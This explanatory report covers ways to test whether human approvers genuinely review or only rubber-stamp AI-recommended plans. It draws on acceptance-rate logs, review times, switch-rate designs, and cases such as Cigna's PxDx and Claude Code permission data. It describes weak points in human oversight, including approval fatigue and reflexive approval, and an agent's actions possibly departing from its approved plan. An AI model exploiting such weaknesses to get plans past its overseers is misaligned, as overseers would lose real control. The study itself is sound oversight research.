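# Measuring whether human approvers choose or rubber-stamp AI-recommended plans

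## What a human approval is supposed to do

In human approval of AI-recommended plans, an AI system drafts several courses of action, marks the one it prefers, and leaves the decision to a person, called the approver. The plans offered for one decision are the menu, and the one the AI marks or argues for is the recommended plan. The approver can accept, change or refuse the recommended plan, and nothing takes effect until they do. For example, a travel assistant might list three itineraries and wait for a click, or a system might draft repair programmes for an official to sign.

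Human approval is supposed to stop bad plans. It is a real check if the approver stops bad plans more often than good ones and the results are better than the AI's pick alone would have produced. Rubber-stamping means approving plans regardless of their quality. An approver can read every page and still sign whatever the AI recommends, because refusing means an afternoon of extra work or an awkward talk with a manager.

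### Why designers leave the choice to a person

Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, states the case most clearly. Older writing on AI risk mostly pictures a single system that holds its own goals, plans internally and then acts on its plans. Drexler contrasts this with what he calls an open agency. In an open agency, generative models produce many different proposals on request, and separate critics help to compare them. Most proposals are discarded, with almost nothing lost, and other systems carry out the selected plan in small steps with a budget and a schedule.

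His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* assigns explicit roles to people and AI systems. AI systems compete to write plans, and people choose among them with advice from other AI systems that compete to find problems in the plans. AI agents then do the work while others monitor it and report back to people, who can revise the plan. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay in the same series, compares this with the way large institutions already run, where planning teams generate alternatives, decision-makers compare them, and operating units carry out the work. Such institutions can send spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands a whole spacecraft.

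This design is attractive because nobody has to trust any single AI system. The protection comes from the structure, and it depends partly on the human's choice. If the approver accepts the recommended plan whatever it is, the system that recommends it makes the decision, and people have to trust that system after all.

Drexler has a partial answer, which is to have rival critics assess the proposals as well as the human approver. The critics have different training and limited contact with one another, so a bad proposal is hard to pass unnoticed because any one of them might expose it. But an organisation that buys a single product to list the options, recommend one and argue for it loses those rival critics, leaving the human approver as the only independent part of the process. Some laws now require a human approver, so organisations have a reason to appoint one whether or not that person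 helps.

### The right to decide and control of the decision

Economists studied this problem between bosses and subordinates long before AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she won't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. He then has real authority without formal authority.

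Their model makes this exact. A boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical at first, at least one of which would be very bad. The boss studies them and learns their value with probability E. The subordinate learns it with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is, she signs his proposal. If neither is, nothing goes ahead. Her expected payoff is

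E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is what the studying costs her. Take a busy boss with E = 0.1, a well-informed subordinate with e = 0.9, and α = 0.8. She really decides in 10% of cases. In 81% she signs what he puts in front of her, and in the other 9% there is no project. Before the cost of studying she gets about 0.75B. If she refused everything she had not studied herself, she would get 0.10B. So she is right to sign, and Aghion and Tirole say as much: a poorly informed boss "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal for fear of picking something worse. Overload pushes E down. A boss with too many decisions on her desk ends up endorsing many projects that she would have rejected had she had the time to look.

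Much of the model concerns motivation and doesn't carry over to AI, because it is people who stop bothering to find good projects when a boss keeps overruling them. The part about information carries over fully. The term α, which measures how far the subordinate's interests overlap with the boss's, is harder to apply. The boss in the model signs because she knows the overlap is large enough to be useful, but often nobody has established this for an AI system.

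Park (2026) makes the connection to AI explicit in *Behavioural feasible set*, arguing that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. He also adds a party missing from the 1997 model, the vendor who trained the system. The vendor has already limited which recommendations the system will produce, and the organisation using it cannot renegotiate those limits.

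People may approve a plan because they lack information about it, but automation bias can lead them to approve it even when they have that information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define this bias as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even against contradictory evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The effect of extra effort is a concern for approval screens where accepting takes one click and refusing takes a written justification.

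Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both individuals and teams. It concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. An approver with this bias can act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when all three plans on a menu fail to account for the same hazard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also describes approval fatigue, in which people who answer a long run of permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they permit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people feel, so the general finding cannot establish how a particular approver behaves.

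One response is to list what an approver needs. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep only the appearance of control, and proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. These lists help find approvers who could not possibly be a check, but meeting every condition does not show that an approver is one. Someone with enough time, all the evidence and a supportive manager may still approve whatever the AI recommends.

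Asking approvers how far they trust the system doesn't help much either. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as a behaviour, separate from the trust that may or may not cause it. They also describe the opposite failure, in which people ignore good advice and lose its benefit. An assessor therefore has to look at what approvers do, and check both whether they accept bad plans and whether they reject good ones.

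### Three questions that need different tests

"Is the approval real?" runs together three questions:

1. Does the choice depend on which plan the AI recommends?
2. Does the choice depend on how good the plan is?
3. Does the human's part improve the result?

In ordinary work it is hard to measure separately how much the AI's recommendation influences an approver, how much the quality of the plans does, and whether the approver improves the outcome. A decent AI mostly recommends good plans, so an approver who only follows the recommendation will also mostly choose good plans and will look discerning. An assessor can measure the recommendation's influence by moving it to a different plan while keeping the plans the same. Measuring the influence of quality requires some recommended plans that are bad. To measure improvement, the assessor has to compare the outcome with what the AI's pick would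 have produced on its own.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright interprets this as evidence that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for each decision. Presumably a judge is blamed more for a mistaken release if the algorithm advised against it. The recommendation would then influence the decision without biasing or persuading the judge.

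The AI's influence on an approver is not a problem in itself, though. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 decisions, each with three plans of which exactly one is sound, and it recommends the sound one 950 times. Four hypothetical approvers take turns reviewing the plans.

| Approver | Depends on the mark? | Depends on quality? | Sound plans chosen | Better than the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs every recommended plan | Yes | No | 950 | No |
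| Throws a die to pick a plan | No | No | about 333 | No |
| Ignores the mark and judges alone, right nine times in ten | No | Yes | 900 | No |
| Usually follows the mark, but swaps 20 of the 50 flawed plans for sound ones and wrongly drops 5 sound ones | Yes | Yes | 965 | Yes |

The approver who signs everything is by definition a rubber stamp, but a sensible one, because following a nearly perfect adviser beats two of the three alternatives. An organisation may reasonably want that person in the role, but they provide no safeguard. The approver who throws a die is independent of the AI but useless. The approver who judges alone is the uncomfortable case, because she thinks hard, knows the work and doesn't rely on the AI, yet the office ends up with 50 fewer sound plans.

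If an AI makes 50 flawed recommendations and 950 sound ones, an approver must be 19 times as likely to correct a flawed one as to reject a sound one just to break even. The required ratio rises as the AI improves. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but in practice they aren't, and stopping one ruinous plan may outweigh many small losses.

Independent and useless refusals also occur in real decisions, not just in invented tables. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and often overrode it. The judges chose between two options rather than from a menu of plans, but the human role is the same. The study compared each judge's rate of missed court dates and new arrests with the rate the algorithm would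 have achieved while releasing the same share of people. On average, overrides raised the rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides no better than random ones. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked alike on paper, so counting overrides would not have separated the two groups.

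### Three ways to agree, and an office to test them in

An approval shows as little about how the approver decided as a refusal does. An invented office can illustrate this and provide example figures for each measurement. The office plans repairs to a city's public buildings and makes 1,200 decisions a year, about five each working day. For every job, an AI system drafts three plans and recommends one. The office's acceptance rate is about 94%, meaning its approvers take the recommended plan 1,128 times a year and depart from it 72 times.

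Suppose three approvers each review the same plans for a leaking school roof. Plan A patches it now, plan B replaces the worst section over the summer, and plan C replaces the whole roof next year. The AI recommends plan B. The first approver sees the recommendation and signs without opening the plans. The second reads all three and leans towards the patch, then reads the AI's note that two earlier patches on the same section failed within a year, checks the repair history, and changes her mind. The third inspected the roof last month and had already settled on a summer replacement, which she finds is also the AI's recommendation. The office's log has the same entry for all three approvers, showing only that they accepted plan B.

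The difference between the approvers shows only when something changes, such as which plan is marked as recommended. If the mark moves to plan C, the approver who signed without reading will sign plan C, and the one who inspected the roof will still want plan B. The decision of the colleague who was persuaded depends on the argument now given for plan C and on how well she can tell a sound argument from a fluent one. A good argument should persuade her, but if a bad one would have persuaded her just as easily, her reading protected the school no better than signing without reading did.

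Even the 72 departures by themselves are weak evidence of judgment. An approver who refused 6% of plans at random would leave the same totals in the log, and would stop flawed and sound plans at the same 6% rate.

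## What approval records can and cannot show

An organisation that requires human approval of AI plans usually logs, for each decision, the plan the AI recommended, whether the approver accepted, changed or refused it, and how long the case stayed open. An assessor can work out acceptance, refusal and edit rates and the time per decision without disturbing anyone, so people tend to offer these figures first as proof that oversight works or has failed.

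Edits need sorting before they are counted, because the entry "accepted with changes" may cover both a corrected postcode and a replaced contractor. In this report, a change to a plan's cost, timing or scope counts as a refusal, and any smaller change counts as an acceptance.

### One acceptance rate, three very different approvers

An approver's acceptance rate depends on three quantities. The share of recommended plans that are sound is q. The false-refusal rate, f, is the share of sound recommended plans that the approver drops for something worse. The catch rate, c, is the share of flawed recommended plans that the approver refuses. If the approver never swaps a sound plan for an equally good one, then

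acceptance = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − c)

Approved sound plans make up q(1 − f) of all recommendations, and approved flawed plans make up (1 − q)(1 − c). If 95% of the example office's recommended plans are sound, its 1,200 decisions a year include 1,140 sound plans and 60 flawed ones. Three different approvers would handle these plans as follows.

| Approver | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | Acceptance rate | Flawed plans approved in a year |
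|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Middling | 35% | 4% | 94.45% | 39 |
| Refuses 5.55% of plans at random | 5.55% | 5.55% | 94.45% | about 57 |

The middling approver stops 21 flawed plans and the random one stops about three, but their acceptance rates are identical, so no amount of extra data would distinguish them by this measure. The perfect approver's rate is only 0.55 percentage points higher, or about seven decisions a year. Chance typically moves a rate based on 1,200 decisions by about 0.7 points, so a year's log is not enough to reliably distinguish the perfect approver from the random one.

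The log supplies only one number, but the formula has three unknowns. Even if the office knew that q was 95%, its acceptance rate of 94% would be consistent with any catch rate. Approvers would reach 94% if they caught no unsound plans and wrongly refused 6.3% of sound ones, or if they caught every unsound plan and wrongly refused 1.1% of sound ones.

The acceptance rate becomes much more useful when somebody has estimated q independently. Approvers cannot catch more flawed plans than they refuse, so

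c ≤ (1 − acceptance) / (1 − q)

If outside engineers judged 20% of the office's recommended plans flawed, that would be 240 a year. The approvers refused 72 plans, so even if every refusal was right, they caught at most 30% of the flawed ones. A high acceptance rate is strong evidence of poor review when separate evidence shows that many of the plans are bad. Otherwise, it may only mean that the AI recommends good plans.

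### Acceptance rates in real systems

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, can ask its user to approve a command before running it, or to approve a whole plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts for commands but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

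If 99 of every 100 commands were harmless, a perfect approver would accept 99%, and users who accept 97% would be refusing three times as many commands as they needed to. Anthropic also had a reason to stress how poorly the approval prompts work, because it was announcing an automated check to replace them.

The 39% is also hard to interpret. Some users reject a plan because it is wrong, and others because reading it makes them realise they wanted something else. Still, the contrast shows that Claude Code users as a group don't simply approve whatever appears. They may be dividing their effort sensibly, by questioning the plan and then approving the steps with little scrutiny. That works only if the steps follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and count this among the shortcuts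 that weaken oversight.

Many decisions are never logged as approvals or refusals. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands. It also found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The 97% acceptance rate therefore covers only the prompts that remain. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put acceptance at 93%. The two figures alone don't show whether users became less careful, the agent proposed better commands, or the mix of prompts changed.

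In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about standing approval rules and then surveyed 115. How closely people looked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time pressure and the likely consequences. The researchers advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. A tool that turned such approvals into a permanent rule would keep applying decisions people made when they were tired. The researchers also recommend separating a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach, which a simple count of refusals does not do.

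Counsellors in Polish job centres agreed with software even more often. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software proposed a profile, and a counsellor could change it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry data showing that counsellors changed it in 0.58% of cases. About a third of the unemployed were placed in the third profile, and most of them were offered no support.

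Counsellors had to type a justification only if they changed a profile. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so ignorance of the option cannot fully explain the low rate of changes. A form that requires a reason only for refusals discourages them, and it leaves the assessor with written reasons for the few refusals but none for the other 99% of decisions.

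Even so, the 0.58% understates how much the counsellors influenced the result. The software calculated the profile from answers the counsellors entered, and they had plenty of discretion over what to enter. For example, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found counsellors ticking "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for homeless people because the list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness. A counsellor could shape the profile through such choices and then accept it, leaving a record of perfect agreement. This influence did not necessarily help the unemployed person, who never saw which boxes the counsellor ticked.

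Something similar may be happening in Catalonia's prisons, where staff interview inmates and enter risk factors into a program called RisCanvi. The program estimates the risk of reoffending and of several other outcomes, and about 100 staff called validators decide whether to accept its rating. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an official as saying that the validators' decisions match the program's rating "in 95% of cases, if not more". That figure is his estimate, and the article gives no count to support it.

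To judge that 95% agreement rate, an assessor would need to know how often the rating is right. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, found that the full version had rated as high risk only about 19% of the people who went on to reoffend. This figure does not by itself show that validators agreed too often, because the audit counted a medium rating as a miss, and a low rating can be reasonable on the evidence even if the person later reoffends. The audit also did not test whether validators corrected the right ratings. It recommended systematically recording who does and does not reoffend, because nobody can keep checking the tool's accuracy without that data.

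High agreement can also come from people learning from the software. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi on participants, including professionals who use the real tool. Participants moved their predictions towards the algorithm's and became slightly more accurate. If validators do the same, some of the 95% reflects good use of advice.

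### Seconds per decision

A very short review time can show that an approver did not examine a case, which an acceptance rate alone cannot. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reviewed internal records from the American health insurer Cigna and found that its doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system called PxDx, in which software flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match a list of accepted ones. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches. Cigna called it "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but 1.2 seconds is too short to open and read a patient's file.

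The denials may still have been correct. Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as simple code matching without AI, used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that Cigna covers only for specific diagnoses. It also said that the system pays the vast majority of claims automatically and that reviews happen after treatment. By this account, a doctor has little to judge, since a code either matches the list or doesn't, and the doctor's signature adds almost nothing.

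Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency, and an outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Appeals like this are a limited guide to how often the system errs, because a company document found by ProPublica estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. The courts have not settled the matter either. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a judge had let part of a lawsuit proceed, and a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) left two named plaintiffs in the case that August.

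An assessor can build a similar test for other kinds of approval by estimating the least time a real review could take. Suppose the three plans on one of the example office's menus total 1,800 words. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes about seven minutes. An approver who signs after 20 seconds has not read them on that screen, though she may have read them elsewhere or, like the approver who inspected the school roof, already know the building. A long time is much weaker evidence that she did read them, because it may include time she spent away from the screen.

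Time per decision may also reflect what managers demand. A follow-up investigation, republished by the American doctors' group PNHP, described Cigna dashboards that allotted doctors four minutes to decide whether to authorise an expensive treatment in advance. Some of the doctors complained that they could not do the job properly in that time. In the Polish job centres, the profiling interview averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds a question. Each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average that year. These worrying figures are evidence about staffing as much as about how conscientious the counsellors were.

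### Patterns inside the log

Comparing approval times within a log is more informative than averaging them. Someone who reads the plans should usually need longer for a new roof than for a broken window. If the office's approvers take 40 seconds over both, something other than the content of the plans probably determines how long they take. They may habitually sign without reading, or be trying to meet a manager's target. But they may also have reviewed the big jobs at a meeting the day before, or receive a one-page summary of every job regardless of size. Complexity is also easy to measure badly. Replacing 200 identical windows is costly but may be simpler to judge than a small damp patch with no obvious cause.

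Refusals should be most common where the AI makes most of its mistakes, and an approver with limited time should check most carefully where mistakes would do the most harm. Refusing 6% of plans whether the repair is minor or major, straightforward or awkward, suggests that the approver is acting out of habit or to meet a quota, but a careful approver would produce the same figures if the AI were equally reliable on all of them. That can happen when an engineer removes the worst major plans before the approver sees the options. The assessor therefore needs to find out who else handles the plans, and at what stage.

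Nearly identical acceptance rates among several approvers are also suspicious. Suppose three people in an office each review 400 recommended plans and accept 375, 376 and 377 of them. Even if they applied exactly the same standard, chance would usually leave their totals several acceptances further apart. Such a close match, especially if it recurs, suggests that they are working to a target or watching one another's totals. The match may be innocent if a supervisor gives everyone a similar mix of jobs and they all follow the same detailed rules. A single year's match could also be a coincidence.

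Similar override rates don't imply similar judgment. The bail judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang overrode the algorithm about equally often whether or not they were skilled at overriding it. In HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), Jędrzej Niklas describes how some Polish job-centre clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, some used the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and others adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. Poland's national override rate of 0.58% doesn't distinguish between these practices.

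Falling refusals over a shift suggest fatigue. In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers, refusals of a planted dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary work, the order of the cases could produce the same decline. Many offices handle urgent or disputed jobs in the morning and routine ones in the afternoon, when there is less to refuse. Refusals would also fall if the AI revised its later plans in response to the morning's refusals. Shuffling the queue for a few weeks would remove the effect of case order, but not the effect of the AI's revisions.

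### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

A log of approvals can also make people look less attentive when they have changed how they supervise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work the agent does in response to a message), compared with 5% for new users, Blockchain News reports.

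Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in when they need to. Part of the rise in interruptions probably follows from the switch to automatic approval itself. A user who is prompted at every step can refuse an unwanted action, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, interrupting is her main way to object. Someone who looked only at refused prompts would wrongly conclude that she had stopped supervising.

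That is a reason to count interruptions, but the counts don't show that experienced users supervise well. The Decoder played down the increase, noting that these users "don't intervene much more often". They still let 91% of turns run without interrupting. At the time of the study, Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the growth in automatic approval may have come from users finding a setting they already wanted. People who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may differ from the average beginner in other ways.

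Interrupting an agent is a weaker safeguard than approving its plan when an action cannot be undone. An approver decides before the plan takes effect, whereas someone watching the agent may stop it just after it has deleted files. An assessor with records of both approvals and interruptions should check what the agent had already done before each interruption, and which harmful actions it completed without being interrupted.

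### Using records to choose where to test

Records are most useful for deciding which approvals to test, and in what order. Suppose 200 of the example office's 1,200 jobs involve the structure of a building, and its approvers refused the recommended plan in four of those (2%) and in 68 of the other 1,000 (6.8%). Suppose also that they spent no longer reading the structural plans than the rest. The structural approvals would then be the ones to test first, because a bad structural plan could bring down a ceiling.

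Before testing anyone, the assessor should ask whether structural engineers check these plans before they reach the menu. If they do, and they send the bad ones back, a 2% refusal rate may be reasonable, and the assessor should examine the engineers' approvals instead. If nobody checks the plans earlier, the assessor should start with the structural jobs. Having an outside engineer grade even 50 of them would give a rough estimate of q and an upper limit on how many flawed plans the approvers could have caught.

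The assessor should also list the decisions that skip approval, such as repairs below a certain cost or types of job someone once marked "don't ask again". These never count as acceptances, however many go wrong. The assessor should also test some decisions drawn at random from the unremarkable parts of the log, because approvers who know which figures their managers watch can leave a case open for seven minutes and occasionally refuse a plan without reading any of the plans.

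## Recording the approver's own choice before the recommendation appears

For the leaking school roof, an assessor can find out which approvers already wanted plan B by asking each of them to choose a plan before they see the AI's recommendation. This first choice is the unaided choice. The approver then sees the recommendation and chooses again, and only the second choice takes effect.

Psychologists developed this two-step design to study how people take advice from one another. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) applied it to AI in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* because counting how often people end up with the AI's answer does not distinguish those the AI persuaded from those who already agreed with it.

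In the example office, the screen would first show the three plans without the AI's mark or its argument for plan B. An approver who knows that a second screen is coming can pick any plan without considering it, so the office has to get approvers to take the first choice seriously. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions in this two-step form and disabled the submit button for the first 30 seconds of each question. A delay like that stops people from answering immediately but doesn't ensure that they think about the question.

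### Agreement and switching

Two simple fractions summarise the results. He and colleagues call them the agreement fraction and the switch fraction; the second is the switch rate.

agreement fraction = final choices that match the recommendation / all choices

switch rate = choices that move to the recommended plan / cases where the unaided choice differed from it

Suppose an assessor draws 200 of the office's decisions at random and has the approvers record their own choice in each before they see the recommendation. Their choice matches the recommendation in 120 cases and differs in 80. After seeing the recommendation, they keep their choice in all 120 matching cases and switch to the recommended plan in 64 of the other 80. The switch rate is 64/80, or 80%. Final agreement is (120 + 64)/200, or 92%.

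A second office with very different habits could produce the same 92%. If its approvers chose the recommended plan unaided in 180 of 200 cases and switched to it in 4 of the other 20, they would also have 184 matches, but their switch rate would be 20%. Approvers in the first office changed 64 decisions after seeing the recommendation, compared with 4 in the second.

Eighty disagreements is still a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the office's switch rate runs from about 70% to 87%. Each of three approvers would have only about 27 disagreements, too few to rank the approvers unless their switch rates differ widely.

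A low switch rate can be a sign of overconfidence. A study by He and colleagues found that people who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI significantly less than people who judged themselves accurately. A high rate can also be sensible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the person can make their own prediction about each case, but an approver with no engineering training can barely do that when choosing between two ways of bracing a wall. Her unaided choice is close to a guess, so she has little reason to keep it when the AI recommends the other option.

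Some of an approver's answers are numbers, such as how many weeks a school hall must close for repairs. Researchers measure movement in those with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the approver first says 4 weeks, the AI recommends 8 and she settles on 7, the weight is (7 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way to the recommendation. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. A negative weight means she moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means she went past it. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. For example, someone who starts at 7 weeks, hears 8 and ends at 10 has a weight of 3.

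### Whether the approver was right to move

To judge whether an approver was right to switch plans, the assessor needs to know which plans were sound. Many studies grade only the advice and the final answer. Schemmer and colleagues also grade the first answer, which gives eight combinations when every question has one right and one wrong answer.

| First choice | Advice | Final choice | Graded without the first choice | Graded with the first choice |
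|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out |
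| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the last four rows because nobody can observe reliance when the person and the AI start with the same answer. Someone who was wrong before she heard the AI's wrong advice made a mistake, but the AI may have had nothing to do with it. The other four rows give a pair of measures:

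relative AI reliance = wrong first choices that moved to correct advice / all wrong first choices that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first choices kept against wrong advice / all right first choices that met wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect approver would score 1 on each.

A choice among three plans is harder to evaluate than a question with two answers, because the approver and the AI can prefer different plans that are both sound or both flawed. Suppose outside engineers grade the plans in the office's 80 disagreements.

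| Unaided choice | Recommended plan | Cases | Moved to the recommended plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Sound | 60 | 51 |
| Sound | Flawed | 5 | 4 |
| Sound | Sound | 12 | 7 |
| Flawed | Flawed | 3 | 2 |

Relative AI reliance is 51/60, or 85%, and relative self-reliance is 1/5, or 20%. The approvers switched to the AI's recommendation 85% of the time when switching helped and 80% of the time when it did harm, so on these figures they could hardly tell good recommendations from bad ones. But the 80% is based on five cases, and one different decision would shift it by 20 points. The cases that matter most are rare when the AI is good. Even if all 1,200 of the year's decisions went through the two steps, only about 30 would involve a sound unaided choice and a flawed recommendation.

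Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and picked the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw the AI's answer without an explanation switched from a wrong answer to correct advice about 30% of the time (relative AI reliance), and kept a right answer against wrong advice about 72% of the time (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That reading seems too generous, because people still gave up a right answer 28% of the time, almost exactly as often as they switched to correct advice. They mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. With explanations, people switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, so they were a little better at telling the two apart.

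*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger body of data. It pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases and switched in 20%. These figures imply an overall switch rate of a little under 30%.

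The example office's 80% is far higher, but the experiments do not establish what rate is acceptable. The AI in those ten datasets was right 77% of the time, and an approver should defer more readily to an AI that is right 95% of the time. The office's approvers also have managers and deadlines, unlike someone labelling hotel reviews online.

The same person's switch rate can also change within an hour. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors make 30 diagnoses in a row. The doctors saw an AI's suggestion after each first answer, and after each case they said how much they trusted the AI. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Assessors should spread the 200 cases over months, because approvers sampled only in the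 week after the AI made an embarrassing mistake will be unusually independent.

### When nobody can be asked first

When the recommendation arrives in the same email as the plans, or a decision is too urgent for two rounds, the assessor can compare two groups of cases instead. In the first group, approvers see the recommendation as usual. In the second, the system stores the AI's recommendation without showing it to the approver. The share of approvers in the second group who pick the recommended plan anyway is an estimate of the share in the first group who would have picked it without seeing the recommendation.

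switch rate ≈ (agreement when shown − agreement when hidden) / (1 − agreement when hidden)

Suppose the office hides the recommendation in 200 randomly chosen cases and its approvers pick the recommended plan in 60% of them. In ordinary work, where they see the recommendation, they pick that plan 94% of the time. The estimated switch rate is (0.94 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 85%.

The calculation assumes that nobody who would have chosen the recommended plan drops it after seeing that the AI recommends it. Berger and colleagues make the same assumption in their model of how people use advice. It is usually reasonable, but some approvers dislike being told what to do, and a weak argument for plan B may put off someone who was leaning towards it. If 5% of those who would have chosen the recommended plan dropped it, the true switch rate would be 92.5%, because more of the others must have switched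 for agreement to reach 94%.

The two groups must also contain similar cases, so the office should choose at random which cases to show without the recommendation. If it hides the recommendation only on small jobs, the comparison will mix the effect of the recommendation with the effect of job size. Approvers who see no recommendation may also read the plans more carefully than usual, in which case their choices will overstate how well the office's approvers judge plans in ordinary work.

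Even when all these assumptions hold, the method gives only an average. It cannot identify which decisions the recommendation changed, so nobody can ask the approvers in the 85% why they changed their choice. Hiding the recommendation also differs from assigning it to a plan at random, which tests whether approvers will follow it whichever plan it favors.

### Committing first may change the decision

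People who have recorded an answer may defend it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared showing radiology readers the AI's finding from the start with showing it only after they had given a provisional answer. Readers who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion.

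*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier experiments with similar results. Deciding first made people less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but it also made experts less likely to use the AI's advice when the AI was more accurate than they were. In a trial with heart sounds, covered later, committing first did not help, so permanently asking approvers to choose first may not be an effective safeguard.

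The two-step design probably understates how often approvers switch in ordinary work. Approvers in the example office switched in 80% of disagreements after recording their own choice, while the comparison with hidden recommendations gave an estimate of 85% for ordinary work. The gap is in the expected direction, but a five-point difference could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. A larger test would randomly select the cases in which approvers record a first choice, then compare final choices between the two groups of cases.

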